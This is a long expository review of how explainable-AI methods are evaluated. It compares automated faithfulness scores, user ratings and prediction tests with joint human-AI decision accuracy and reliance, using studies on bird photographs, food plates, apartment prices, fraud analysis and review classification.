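# Evaluating explanation methods by joint human-AI decision accuracy and reliance

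## What can be measured about an explanation method?

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of machine-learning research that develops *explanation methods*, which are procedures that supplement an AI system's output with information meant to show people why the system produced it. People need these methods because a modern neural network computes its output using millions of numerical parameters, and nobody can read a reason directly from them. Researchers often justify explanation methods by saying that they help people make better decisions. An experiment with people can test that claim, but most published evaluations have tested something else.

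### The decision setting

The claim assumes that a person uses an AI system to help decide a case, for example which bird a photograph shows, whether a scan shows cancer, or whether to approve a loan. The system recommends an answer, the *AI advice*, and an explanation comes with it. The person also sees the case, makes the final decision, and may ignore both the advice and the explanation. *Explain To Decide* (Rogha, 2023) describes the hope that machines contribute speed and consistency while people contribute a sense of context, so that together they do better than either would alone. The most direct measure of success is *joint accuracy*, the share of final decisions that are correct when a person decides with AI advice.

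Merlin, a phone app for identifying birds, is an everyday example. A user uploads a photograph, the app lists the species that best match it, and the user decides which bird it is using the list and their own knowledge. For *Help Me Help the AI* (2022), Kim, Watkins and colleagues interviewed 20 Merlin users and showed them several kinds of explanation for the same photographs. The explanations were mock-ups because the researchers had no access to the app's model. Studies of explanation methods often use birds, largely because there is a public dataset of 11,788 photographs covering 200 North American species. Birds also make it easy to compare the main kinds of explanation.

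### Five explanations of one photograph

Suppose the photograph shows a western grebe, a water bird with a long white neck, a pointed yellow beak and a red eye, and the AI's advice is "western grebe". The person might see any of the following next to this advice.

| Kind of explanation | What appears beside the advice |
|---|---|
| Feature attribution | The same photograph with a heatmap over it, brightest on the regions that counted most towards the answer |
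| Similar examples | A few training photographs of western grebes that the model treats as close to this one |
| Rules | "If the eye is red and the neck is long and white, then western grebe" |
| Named concepts | A list of attributes with their weights: red eye, for; long white neck, for; hooked beak, against |
| Written reasons | "This is a western grebe because this bird has a long white neck…" |

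These categories overlap. Kim and colleagues also showed their interviewees a prototype explanation, which draws boxes on parts of the photograph and pairs each with a similar part of a training photograph, so it combines elements of a heatmap and an example. The methods also differ in where the explanation comes from. In *post hoc* methods, a separate procedure examines a finished model. Other methods belong to models built to be explainable, such as the concept bottleneck model, which first predicts named concepts and then computes its answer from those alone.

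The written sentence in the table comes from *Generating Visual Explanations* by Hendricks, Akata and colleagues (2016). Their system shows why the origin of an explanation matters. It takes the photograph and the predicted species and writes a sentence. In training, the researchers rewarded sentences that matched human descriptions of the photograph, and sentences from which a second network could recover the species. Training did not reward sentences for matching how the classifier reached its answer. The red eye may be in the picture, and may distinguish grebes from albatrosses, without having played any part in the classification. Hendricks and colleagues call their sentences *justification*, as opposed to *introspection*, which would report how the model arrived at the output. They chose justification because they thought it more useful to people who do not know how vision systems work.

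An explanation of how a model identified a bird can be true of the bird but false of the model. If the model is bad, an accurate explanation of it can look absurd. Researchers call agreement with the model's actual workings *faithfulness* and agreement with what a person finds reasonable *plausibility*. Neither property is the same as being useful for a decision.

### Automated scores

The easiest evidence to collect comes from automated scores, which require no human participants. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) catalogues the scores in use. In a deletion test, the researcher masks the features that the explanation marks as important, one by one, and records how fast the model's output changes. If the explanation is faithful, the output should drop steeply. In a parameter randomization check, the researcher scrambles the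 model's internal values and generates the explanation again. If the explanation looks the same as before, it cannot have depended on anything the model had learned. Other scores measure how many elements an explanation contains or, for written reasons, how closely the words match sentences that people wrote.

Automated scores can reveal faults that people miss when they look at an explanation. Nauta and colleagues cite a finding that some heatmaps look much like the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines regardless of what the model has learned. A viewer who sees a bird's outline highlighted can mistake it for the reason behind the model's prediction. Automated scores are also quick enough to compare thousands of variants of a method, and some researchers prefer them because studies with people favour simple explanations that fit expectations over ones closer to what the network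 does.

Their weakness is that an explanation can pass a faithfulness test and still mislead its reader. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give an example small enough to work through by hand. Let Y be the quantity to predict and let X₂ be a nuisance that is statistically independent of Y. The only other measurement available is X₁ = Y − X₂. The best linear model simply adds the two measurements:

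X₁ + X₂ = (Y − X₂) + X₂ = Y

The prediction is perfect, and the model gives X₂ as much weight as X₁. An attribution method that reports weights will mark both as equally important. A deletion test will also mark X₂ as important, since removing it ruins the prediction. Yet X₂ on its own carries no information about Y; the model needs it only to cancel noise in X₁. Haufe and colleagues give a medical example. Suppose a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure varies with age, so a good model uses age to correct the reading. A doctor who sees age highlighted and concludes that age points to the disease is wrong, even though the explanation describes the model accurately. According to Haufe and colleagues, widely used methods such as LIME and SHAP, which assign each input feature a share of the credit for an output, also give importance to such variables.

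### Ratings

Researchers can ask people whether an explanation is clear, whether it satisfies them, and whether it makes them trust the system more, instead of computing a score. In *Grounding Visual Explanations* (2018), crowd workers compared written explanations of bird photographs with and without boxes drawn around the parts the text mentioned. The workers found the boxed version more informative 41.9% of the time and saw no difference 49.3% of the time. Other studies ask people how much they agree with a statement on a five-point scale.

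Ratings are the right evidence for some questions, such as whether people can tell what a heatmap is meant to convey or find it tiresome. But a rating of an explanation is partly a rating of the model behind it. When an explanation looks unreasonable, the fault may lie in the model's reasoning or in the explanation method, and viewers usually can't tell which. The questions can also be very weak. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) report in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* that many of the human evaluations they collected came down to asking "Do you think this is explainable – yes or no?" Some compared the new method with an alternative full of grammatical errors. Even a well-designed rating measures people's attitudes, and whether those attitudes predict their decisions has to be tested separately.

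### Prediction tests

A *prediction test* asks people to work out what the model will do. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) describes the two main forms. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output, whether or not that output is right. In counterfactual simulation, the person also sees the output and says what would need to change for the model to give a different one.

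*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) reports a test of the first form that used photographs of food. Participants saw 24 plates, and a simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a given percentage of the nutrients in each. Participants saw the true fat content and an explanation, either a list of the ingredients the AI had recognized or four similar plates, and then predicted the AI's decision. The AI was wrong on six plates. On one, it mistook apples and beets for avocados and bacon, and a participant who noticed this in the ingredient list could predict the error.

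This task has right and wrong answers, unlike a rating. It shows whether an explanation gives people a usable understanding of the model's behaviour, which an opinion survey cannot. But participants must study the explanation because the task consists of nothing else. Real decisions seldom require this, and someone making one may glance at the advice and move on. The participants here also knew the correct answer when they predicted the model's errors, whereas the difficulty in practice is noticing an error without being told the correct answer.

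### Decisions made with the AI's help

In their second experiment, Buçinca and colleagues used the same plates but no longer showed participants the true fat content. Participants now had to decide for themselves whether it exceeded the threshold. One group worked without AI, another saw only the AI's recommendation, and a third saw the recommendation with an explanation. Those who saw a recommendation were free to ignore it. The experiment measured the accuracy of participants' own answers.

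Only this kind of evidence bears directly on the claim that explanations help people decide better. However, the result depends on the combination of task, participants, advice and explanation, and may not hold when one of them changes. It also does not show whether the explanation is faithful. If an AI is right far more often than the people it advises, anything that persuades them to follow it will raise joint accuracy, including an invented reason. Researchers therefore also record *reliance*, the observable act of adopting the advice, and separate the cases where the advice was right from those where it was wrong.

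### The taxonomy of 2017

Much of the literature classifies evaluations using Doshi-Velez and Kim's three categories. *Functionally grounded* evaluation uses no people and measures a formal proxy for explanation quality, such as the depth of a decision tree. *Human-grounded* evaluation uses lay people on simplified tasks that keep the essence of the real one. *Application-grounded* evaluation has domain experts do all or part of the real task, as when doctors perform diagnoses.

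Automated scores are functionally grounded, and ratings and prediction tests are usually human-grounded. Decisions are harder to place because the scheme ranks studies by how realistic the people and the task are, not by what they measure. A crowd worker judging the fat on a plate makes an actual decision without any expertise. Buçinca and colleagues count their decision task as application-grounded because ordinary eaters are the intended users, which is reasonable for nutrition but would not be for radiology. A hospital study in which radiologists only say whether they like a heatmap has realistic participants but does not measure decisions.

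Cost explains much of why researchers choose one level over another. *HIVE* (2021), a set of 19 studies of visual explanations, recruited 950 crowd workers, who took about 7 to 14 minutes each on average. Experts are scarcer. In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, Wagner and Schlippe (2026) cite a review in which user studies averaged 8.3 participants and the largest had 21, though they found two larger studies, with 60 and 77.

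Doshi-Velez and Kim did not regard the simpler levels of evaluation as substitutes on their own. They considered an automated proxy most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the class of model it applies to, though they also allowed it for immature methods and where human experiments would be unethical. They listed as an open problem the question of which proxies predict success on which real tasks. They imagined a large table with real tasks as rows, methods as columns and measured performance in the cells, which could be used to learn what makes tasks alike. They warned that filling it would be expensive, since every cell needs a study in a real application.

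### How rarely anyone asks people

Suh and colleagues worked with a librarian to collect 18,254 XAI papers from the Scopus database. Only 253 had terms in the title or abstract that suggested an evaluation with people, and 128 of those, or 0.7% of the full set, contained one. This share is probably too low, because the search terms included phrases such as "user evaluation" and "human experiment" but not the common phrase "user study", so papers that used only that phrase would have been missed. Suh and colleagues acknowledge that their criteria may be off, but note that even a tenfold error would put the share at only 7%.

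Counts based on the papers' contents are higher. Nauta and colleagues examined 312 papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced an explanation method at major computer-science conferences. Of these, 22% included a user study, and 23% of those studies used domain experts, or about 5% of all the papers. A third offered only a few convincing-looking examples. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) had a language model classify 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences of 2023 and 2024. By its classification, 11% included user studies and 56% claimed to test faithfulness. The researchers checked 25 of its answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them. The two figures for user studies, 22% and 11%, do not establish a decline, because the two groups selected their papers differently and Moshkovitz and colleagues left out the human-computer interaction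 conferences, where user studies are more common. A reasonable estimate is that a tenth to a fifth of papers on the machine-learning side of the field include a user study. All these counts include any study with people, even one that asked only a yes-or-no question about clarity, so they are upper limits on the share of papers that measured decisions.

### Purposes other than deciding

Some methods that lack such a test don't need one. When Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project, 52.9% named debugging a model among their goals, and 58.8% wanted to understand patterns in data. A developer who uses a heatmap to discover that an image classifier depends on a watermark isn't deciding a case. The test there is whether people find more of the model's faults when they have the explanation. Several of the Merlin users hoped to learn to recognize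 birds unaided, or to take photographs that the app could handle better, so the test for them is how well they can do these things afterwards.

In contestation, the explanation is for the person affected by the decision rather than the person making it. If a bank refuses someone a loan, that applicant wants to know whether the refusal rests on an error, or what would have to change for the bank to approve the loan. An explanation serves the applicant if it exposes the error or if the change it recommends works, whether or not it makes the bank's staff more accurate. Haufe and colleagues caution that a change may reverse the model's output without affecting the applicant's actual chance of repaying.

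The European Union's AI Act, as quoted by Haufe and colleagues, requires high-risk systems to be designed so as "to enable deployers to interpret the system's output and use it appropriately". Requiring appropriate use is close to a requirement about decisions, so experiments on joint accuracy and reliance could inform it. Enabling deployers to interpret the output is a separate requirement, and a deployer could owe people an intelligible account of an output even if the account never improved a decision. Only 8.8% of respondents to the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues gave regulatory compliance as a goal.

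## Do ratings and prediction tests show whether people will decide better?

Ratings and prediction tests cost less than decision experiments, and researchers could use them instead if they led to the same choice of explanation method. Buçinca and colleagues evaluated the same explanations both ways, using their photographs of food, and the results did not agree.

### The same plates in two tasks

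In both online experiments, the simulated AI was right on 75% of the 24 plates. Participants who received explanations saw similar plates in one half of the session and the ingredients the AI had recognized in the other, in random order. Each half contained three of the AI's six errors.

For the prediction test, the researchers recruited 200 US adults through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and analysed 183 after dropping those who failed questions such as what colour the sky is. For the decision task, they analysed 102 people, of whom 18 worked without AI, 19 saw advice only, and 65 saw advice with explanations. Participants rated their trust in the AI on a five-point scale and said at the end which version they preferred.

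| | Prediction test, similar plates | Prediction test, ingredients | Decision task, similar plates | Decision task, ingredients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean trust (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Preferred this version | 62% | 38% | 37% | 63% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.63 | 0.48 |

"Correct" means anticipating the AI's output in the prediction test and being right about the fat in the decision task.

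In the prediction test, people trusted and preferred the similar plates, so a developer relying on those ratings would have chosen them. In the decision task, people trusted the ingredient lists more, and 68% called that version the more helpful one. Yet when the AI's advice was wrong, they got only 48% of the plates right with ingredient lists, against 63% with similar plates. The prediction test did not reveal this gap, because people predicted the AI equally well with both types (0.64).

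This gap applies only to wrong advice. When the advice was right, participants were correct on 78% of plates with similar plates and 81% with ingredients, a difference that could easily be chance. Weighting the results for right and wrong advice by how often the AI gave each yields a joint accuracy of about 74% for similar plates and 73% for ingredients. People who went by their preference would have been almost as accurate overall, but they would have accepted more of the AI's errors. How much that matters depends on how much harm an undetected error does.

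Ratings also matched decision accuracy better on a coarser question, whether to show an explanation at all. People with explanations trusted the AI more than the advice-only group did (3.56 against 3.17), found it more helpful (3.78 against 3.26), and were more accurate (74% against 68%).

### Mental effort

Buçinca and colleagues attribute the reversal to people's tendency to avoid mental effort when they can. In the prediction test, participants rated the ingredient lists as more mentally demanding than the similar plates (2.94 against 2.79 out of 5). Since that task made them study the explanations, they preferred the easier type. In the decision task, participants could accept the AI's advice without studying the explanation, and the researchers suspect that many did so when it was a list of ingredients. They add that a more demanding explanation may have made the AI seem more competent.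 Together, these two tendencies would lead people to trust the AI highly but detect its errors poorly.

The account is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. The researchers asked about mental demand only in the prediction test, and they did not measure whether participants in the decision task read the explanations. Photographs of similar plates may also be better at exposing this AI's mistakes. In one case it mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, and a row of photographs of fries beside the churros would make that error easy to notice.

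A third, smaller study gave the effort account some unexpected support. Eleven people, mostly graduate students, did the decision task in person while saying their thoughts aloud. Eight preferred the similar plates and ten found them easier to understand. These results resemble those from the prediction test more than those from the online decision task. Buçinca and colleagues think that having to talk made people study the explanations. If so, thinking aloud, a standard way to test an interface, changes the behaviour that the researcher wants to observe. The results may also reflect differences between these participants and crowd workers. Even in this group, many said that errors were easier to spot with similar plates, yet they agreed with wrong advice more often when they had them.

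### How far two explanation types can take the argument

The experiments show that ratings, prediction tests and decisions can diverge, but not how often they do. With only two explanation types to rank, a random guess would be right half the time. Estimating how well ratings and prediction tests predict decisions would require measuring all three for many explanation methods on several tasks.

The comparison between explanations and advice alone includes only 19 people in the advice-only group. Its statistical test also treated each person's 24 answers as independent, although answers from one person tend to resemble each other. This makes the six-point advantage look more certain than it is. The comparison between the two explanation types is more reliable because it compares the same 65 people under both. But each person saw only three wrong recommendations with each type, so a gap of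 15 percentage points amounts to less than half a plate per person. Buçinca and colleagues report repeating both experiments and finding the same significant differences, but they give no figures.

Other differences between the two experiments might also have contributed to the reversal. Only participants in the prediction test knew the true fat content, and they earned $2, while participants in the decision task earned $5. The explanations in the decision task also stated the recommended answer. The AI was simulated, so the researchers chose its errors and wrote its explanations. A real model may make errors that neither type of explanation would expose.

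### Predicting a model without correcting it

Much larger experiments support the same conclusion about prediction tests. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked 3,800 people in four experiments to estimate New York apartment prices with a model's help. The model was a simple formula that used either two or eight features of the apartment and added, for example, $350,000 for each bathroom. Some participants saw the formula, and others saw only the price it produced. Everyone saw the same apartments with the same recommended prices, so any difference in behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

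The first experiment had 1,250 participants. Those shown a model guessed what price it would predict for an apartment, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing the model's predictions, as the researchers had expected. But on ten ordinary apartments, they followed the model no more closely than people who saw only the output of the eight-feature version. Following it more closely would have helped them, because the model was more accurate than they were.

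The formula overpriced the last two apartments, which had odd layouts. For an invented one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, participants who could see a formula stayed closer to its inflated price than those who could not. For a real one-bedroom apartment with two bathrooms, their estimates were further from the actual sale price than those of the other participants. So the presentation that did best on the prediction test did not improve estimates for ordinary apartments, and showing the formula made estimates worse for unusual ones.

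The harm depended on the procedure. It recurred in the second experiment, which used lower prices, but not in the third, in which people estimated all the prices themselves before they saw the model. In the fourth, it reappeared unless a message drew attention to the strange layout. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the numbers in a visible formula distract people from the apartment itself. They also considered that guessing the model's price might anchor people to it, but nobody had to guess in the fourth experiment, so such anchoring can't be the whole explanation.

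These experiments provide much stronger evidence against prediction tests than against ratings. None of the first three found an increase in following, and the first two measured the gain in prediction directly. The evidence against ratings comes from the first experiment, where participants reported slightly more confidence in the visible two-feature model than in the hidden eight-feature one, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not follow it more. Buçinca and colleagues cite this as evidence that self-reports mislead. However, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had not planned the comparison in advance, and the difference in confidence did not recur in the second experiment.

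### Trust that follows the explanation

A trust rating is informative only if it depends on the system's quality. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) showed how to raise trust without changing the system. They built a model for bail decisions that used race and gender, the two factors that law students in their survey most wanted to exclude. The model ignored earlier jail terms and missed court dates, which the students most wanted to include. They then generated sets of if-then rules that approximated the model's outputs and presented these rules as explanations.

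Such rules can match a model's outputs while giving the wrong reasons for them. Suppose two features, x₁ and x₂, always have the same value. The model outputs "risky" whenever x₂ ≥ 0, but the rule in the explanation is x₁ ≥ 0. The rule matches the model's output in every case, although the model never uses x₁. Real features are less strongly correlated, but the explanations in the study still agreed with the model on 97% to 99% of cases.

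Forty-one law students each saw either the model itself or one of three explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it. Of those who saw the model, 9.1% said yes, as did 10% of those who saw an explanation that included race and gender. With an explanation that left out race and gender, 70% said yes, and with one that also included jail terms and missed court dates, 88% did. The researchers had warned everyone that the explanations showed correlations, not causes.

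With about ten people per group, the percentages are rough, but a gap between one in ten and seven or more in ten is too wide to dismiss. Nobody in the study judged a bail case with the model's help, so it can't show that the misleading explanations would have made decisions worse. It does show that a trust score can rise ninefold with no change in the system. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021) states that an explanation should increase trust only where trust is justified. A researcher who reports higher trust therefore also needs evidence that the trust is justified.

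Measuring joint accuracy might also have missed the problem, because an experiment that scored only correct decisions would not have recorded the students' objection. They objected to the factors the bail model used, not to how often it erred, and the model was right on 83% of the cases held back for testing.

### Clarity and accuracy among fraud analysts

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) provides newer evidence from people closer to real users. It collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 analysts, some of them professional fraud reviewers. The cases came from five datasets, including real financial transactions. Analysts saw a model's risk score, usually with a bar chart of how much each feature had contributed to it, and decided whether the case was a risk. They also rated their confidence and whether the explanation was clear or confusing.

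The charts looked the same throughout, but the researchers computed the contributions with eight variants of the Shapley value, the credit-sharing formula behind SHAP. Each variant substitutes something different for a feature to calculate how the model would behave without it.

The choice of variant affected the ratings. The odds that an analyst called an explanation clear were 1.52 times the average for the clearest variant and 0.57 times the average for the most confusing. Three variants raised the odds of higher confidence by about half compared with no explanation, but none of the eight reliably changed accuracy. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output uncritically. They infer this risk from the rise in confidence without a reliable change in accuracy, because their outcome measures did not separate following wrong scores from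 following right ones.

The study compares variants and does not correlate each analyst's ratings with their accuracy. As a crude check, the rank correlation between the eight variants' published clarity and accuracy estimates is about 0.3. The variant that analysts found clearest also had the highest accuracy estimate, while one of above-average clarity had the lowest. With only eight variants and such imprecise accuracy estimates, this correlation can't be distinguished from zero. If the variants truly do not differ in accuracy, there were also no differences for the ratings to predict. The study does show, with a real explanation method and trained users, that clarity or confidence can visibly improve without a detectable improvement in decisions.

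### The case for keeping the cheaper measures

Many studies take their rating questions from scales by the psychologist Robert Hoffman and his colleagues, or from similar scales. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) defines explanation satisfaction as the degree to which users feel that they understand the system. To measure it, people rate how far they agree that an explanation is complete, detailed enough and useful for their goals. On a companion scale, they rate their trust in the tool, for example whether it is predictable and whether they feel safe relying on it.

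Hoffman and colleagues call the short satisfaction scale "very easy to administer and score". They asked 35 practitioners at a research meeting whether each item belonged in the scale, and had eight volunteers use it to rate good and deliberately bad explanations of things like cruise control. The good explanations scored higher on average (42.75 against 30.00), though with so few raters the difference fell just short of conventional statistical significance. Answers to the different items also agreed well with one another. These checks don't test whether satisfied people decide better. Agreement among rating questions is also common. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) found that ratings of trust, completeness, consistency and other qualities rose and fell together across 30 scenarios, so adding more rating questions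 adds little independent evidence.

In *Measures for explainable AI* (2023), the revised version of their scales, Hoffman's group lists the claim that satisfying explanations improve performance as a hypothesis to test. They never proposed satisfaction as a replacement for measuring performance, and they note that people may feel satisfied when their understanding is flawed.

The best argument for ratings is that an explanation can't help anyone who refuses to use the system. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that, compared with having no model, the simple visible formula improved estimates of ordinary apartments about as much as any other presentation did. They argue that if people are more willing to adopt a model they can see, that willingness alone could improve decisions across an organization. Their experiments did not measure adoption, and saying you would use a tool is weaker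 evidence than using it. But a decision experiment that shows the advice to every participant can't detect this benefit. People can also use ratings to record an objection like that of the law students, provided the explanation shows them what they might object to.

Prediction tests are useful when a job requires people to anticipate a model, because the test is then close to the task itself. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues designed their trick apartments by looking at the formula and noticing how much it added for each bathroom. That kind of understanding helps someone inspecting a model for weaknesses, even if it doesn't help someone pricing a single apartment. A prediction test can also help diagnose a disappointing decision experiment. If people can't predict the model even when they study the explanation, the explanation is probably unclear or uninformative. If they predict it well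 and still accept its errors, a clearer explanation is unlikely to help much.

It therefore makes sense to use both measures alongside measures of people's decisions, as Buçinca and colleagues recommend for ratings. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people told right advice from wrong, and 20 of them also collected subjective ratings. Comparing the ratings with the decisions across such experiments would give a better estimate of how often ratings mislead than comparing any single pair of explanations can.

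## What should human-AI accuracy be compared with?

In the decision task with photographs of food, people given advice and an explanation were right on 74% of the plates, compared with 68% for people given only advice and 75% for the AI alone. People working without AI were right on 46%, according to a table of earlier experiments in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021). Whether 74% is a good result therefore depends on which of these figures it is compared with.

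### Four comparisons

| Compare people who have advice and an explanation with | To find out |
|---|---|
| People working without AI | Whether the whole system helps them |
| The AI working alone | Whether the person adds anything to the AI |
| People who see advice only | Whether the explanation adds anything to the advice |
| People who see advice and a confidence score | Whether the explanation adds anything to a single number |

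A *confidence score* is the probability that a model assigns to its answer, such as 63% for "this review is positive". Most models can produce one without extra computation. If showing people highlighted words leads to no better decisions than showing them the score, a developer who wants to improve accuracy has little reason to build the highlighting.

Comparing human-AI accuracy with that of the AI alone requires no extra participants, but the AI's accuracy must be measured on the same cases that people judged. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) asked people to guess from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The model was right on 84% of the cases held back for testing, but on only 75% of those in the experiment, which deliberately included more cases where the model had low confidence. People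 who scored 80% with the model's help would therefore have beaten it, but would appear to have done worse if their score were compared with the 84%.

When people with AI advice beat both the unaided person and the AI alone, researchers call the result *complementarity*. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) state the condition formally in *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*. Let L_H, L_AI and L_HAI be the average errors of the person, the AI, and the person with the AI on the same cases. Complementarity holds when

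L_HAI < min(L_H, L_AI)

For the food plates, the error rates were 54% for the person, 25% for the AI and 26% for the two together, so they narrowly missed complementarity. Even when a person and an AI do achieve complementarity, the explanation may have contributed nothing, because people can achieve it with the AI's advice and no explanation.

### When the advice does the work

*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* by Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2020) shows why a study needs an advice-only condition. Its 300 participants each did one of two tasks. One was the census task, with the income threshold adjusted for inflation. The other was to judge whether a criminal defendant would reoffend within two years, using records from COMPAS, a system that scores defendants for risk. In each task, 50 people saw only the facts of the case, 50 also saw the AI's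 prediction, and 50 saw the prediction with a short if-then rule sufficient to produce it. Each person judged 50 cases, and guessing would have been right half the time.

On the census task, people who saw predictions with rules were clearly more accurate than people without AI (p < 0.001). People who saw only the prediction also beat the unaided group (p < 0.01), and the two AI groups did not differ reliably (p = 0.28). Alufaisan and colleagues write that without the prediction-only group, crediting the explanation would have been "a reasonable but flawed inference". They planned their sample size to detect a medium-sized effect, so they could easily have missed a gain of two or three percentage points from the explanation, but they can rule out that it accounted for most of the improvement.

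On the reoffending task, neither kind of help made a detectable difference. Unaided people were right 63.7% of the time and the AI about 69%, so always following the AI would have raised their accuracy by only about five percentage points.

A little arithmetic shows how much an explanation can appear to achieve just by making people more obedient. Suppose a person adopts the AI's answer on a share f of cases, with no regard to whether the advice is right, and otherwise keeps their own. If the AI's accuracy is a and the person's is h, then

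joint accuracy = f × a + (1 − f) × h

Raising f by 0.2 raises accuracy by 0.2 × (a − h). In an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%, so following the AI on an extra fifth of the cases would add about seven points, even if people couldn't tell when it was wrong. Zhang and colleagues suspected that something like this had happened, because every feature tested in that experiment, including explanations, had led people to accept more of the AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong.

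Without an unaided group, a study cannot test whether AI advice helps, and the reoffending task shows that it sometimes doesn't. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) compared explanations written by a language model with plain advice and had no group without AI, so it can test only what the written explanation adds.

### When a number does as well

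If a study adds a confidence score and an explanation together and compares the pair with AI advice alone, readers can't tell which of them helped. The score can help by itself. In *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making*, Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues (2023) had 445 people judge incomes, credit risks or students' grades. Advice alone raised accuracy well above that of unaided people, and displaying the AI's uncertainty raised it slightly further (p = 0.049). The test was favourable because the researchers made sure the displayed uncertainty matched the AI's errors by using the true answers, which aren't available when a real decision has yet to be made.

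Zhang and colleagues got a less encouraging result with 72 people. Some participants saw a confidence score showing how often the AI was right on similar cases. They followed the AI more when the score was high, as they should, but their final answers were no more accurate. The cases that were hard for the AI were also hard for people, so participants who doubted its answer had no better one of their own. Explanations neither improved accuracy nor led participants to follow the AI more when its confidence was high. But each condition had only nine people, so the study could have missed effects of the explanations, as well as small gains in accuracy from the scores.

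### An AI no more accurate than the people it advises

Bansal and colleagues noticed that in earlier studies people with AI help had done better than people alone, but never better than the AI. Their table includes these results:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 51.1% | 87.0% | 74.6% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews, later study | 54.6% | 86.3% | 74.0% |
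| Judging income from census data | 65% | 75% | 73% |
| Judging the fat in a plate of food | 46% | 75% | 74% |
| Pricing apartments (average error) | $331,000 | $200,000 | $232,000 |

In each of these studies, using the AI alone would have given better results than any explanation did. The same was true of the studies in their table on loan defaults and low blood oxygen during surgery. The caption's claim that explanations improved accuracy in these studies is overstated. Zhang and colleagues found no gain on the income task, and showing people the formula in the apartment experiments did not improve their estimates for ordinary apartments.

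Bansal and colleagues chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people, to give people a fair chance of beating it. In two of the tasks, participants judged whether reviews were mostly positive, with beer reviews in one and book reviews in the other. Each used 50 reviews, and the AI was right on 84% of them. The third task used 20 questions from the LSAT, the admission test for US law schools. The AI scored 65% on these questions, and people in a pilot study scored 67%. The researchers recruited 1,626 crowd workers, and about 100 remained in each condition after screening.

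The payment scheme also discouraged copying the AI. For the reviews, participants earned five cents for each correct answer, plus 50 cents if their accuracy exceeded 90% or a dollar if it exceeded 95%. Someone who always agreed with the AI would score 84% and miss both bonuses. The incentive was weaker on the LSAT questions, where copying the AI was enough to earn the bonus for 50% accuracy but not the one for 85%.

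In Bansal and colleagues' study, one group worked alone, another saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, and the remaining groups also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the basic explanation highlighted the words that had counted most towards the recommended answer. No group saw the recommendation without the confidence, because the researchers considered the two together a stronger baseline. Their results therefore can't separate the benefit of the recommendation from that of the confidence, or show whether explanations would help users of a system that doesn't display its confidence.

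On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's advice and its confidence were right 89% of the time. Adding highlighted words gave 88%, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.24). Individual scores varied little enough to make this null result fairly informative, and a rough calculation from the published figures suggests that any true benefit of highlighting was below one percentage point. People with AI help also beat the AI on the book reviews and the LSAT questions, where explanations again made no significant difference.

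### Gains and losses that cancel

The averages combined two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and LSAT questions, people who saw an explanation of the recommended answer did better than the confidence group when the recommendation was right, and worse when it was wrong. If the AI is right on 42 reviews and wrong on 8, a gain of one percentage point on the 42 offsets a loss of about five points on the 8. Overall accuracy would then stay the same, even though people accepted more of the AI's errors.

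On the book reviews, by contrast, the explanation improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues point out that most people working alone got those particular reviews right. Participants who saw the AI make obvious mistakes may have learned to discount it. Of those whose comments the researchers analysed, 30% said they had mostly ignored the AI, compared with 11% on the LSAT questions.

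The researchers designed *adaptive explanations* to prevent such losses. When the AI was confident, it explained only its recommendation. When its confidence fell below the median, about 89%, it also highlighted the evidence for the opposite answer. This made people agree with the AI less often when it was unsure, but accuracy did not improve significantly on any task. Doubting the AI helps only if the person can then find the right answer. The confidence score may also have left the explanations little to add. In each set of reviews, seven of the AI's eight errors fell among the 25 reviews on which it was less confident, so anyone who treated a low score as a warning was already alerted to those seven.

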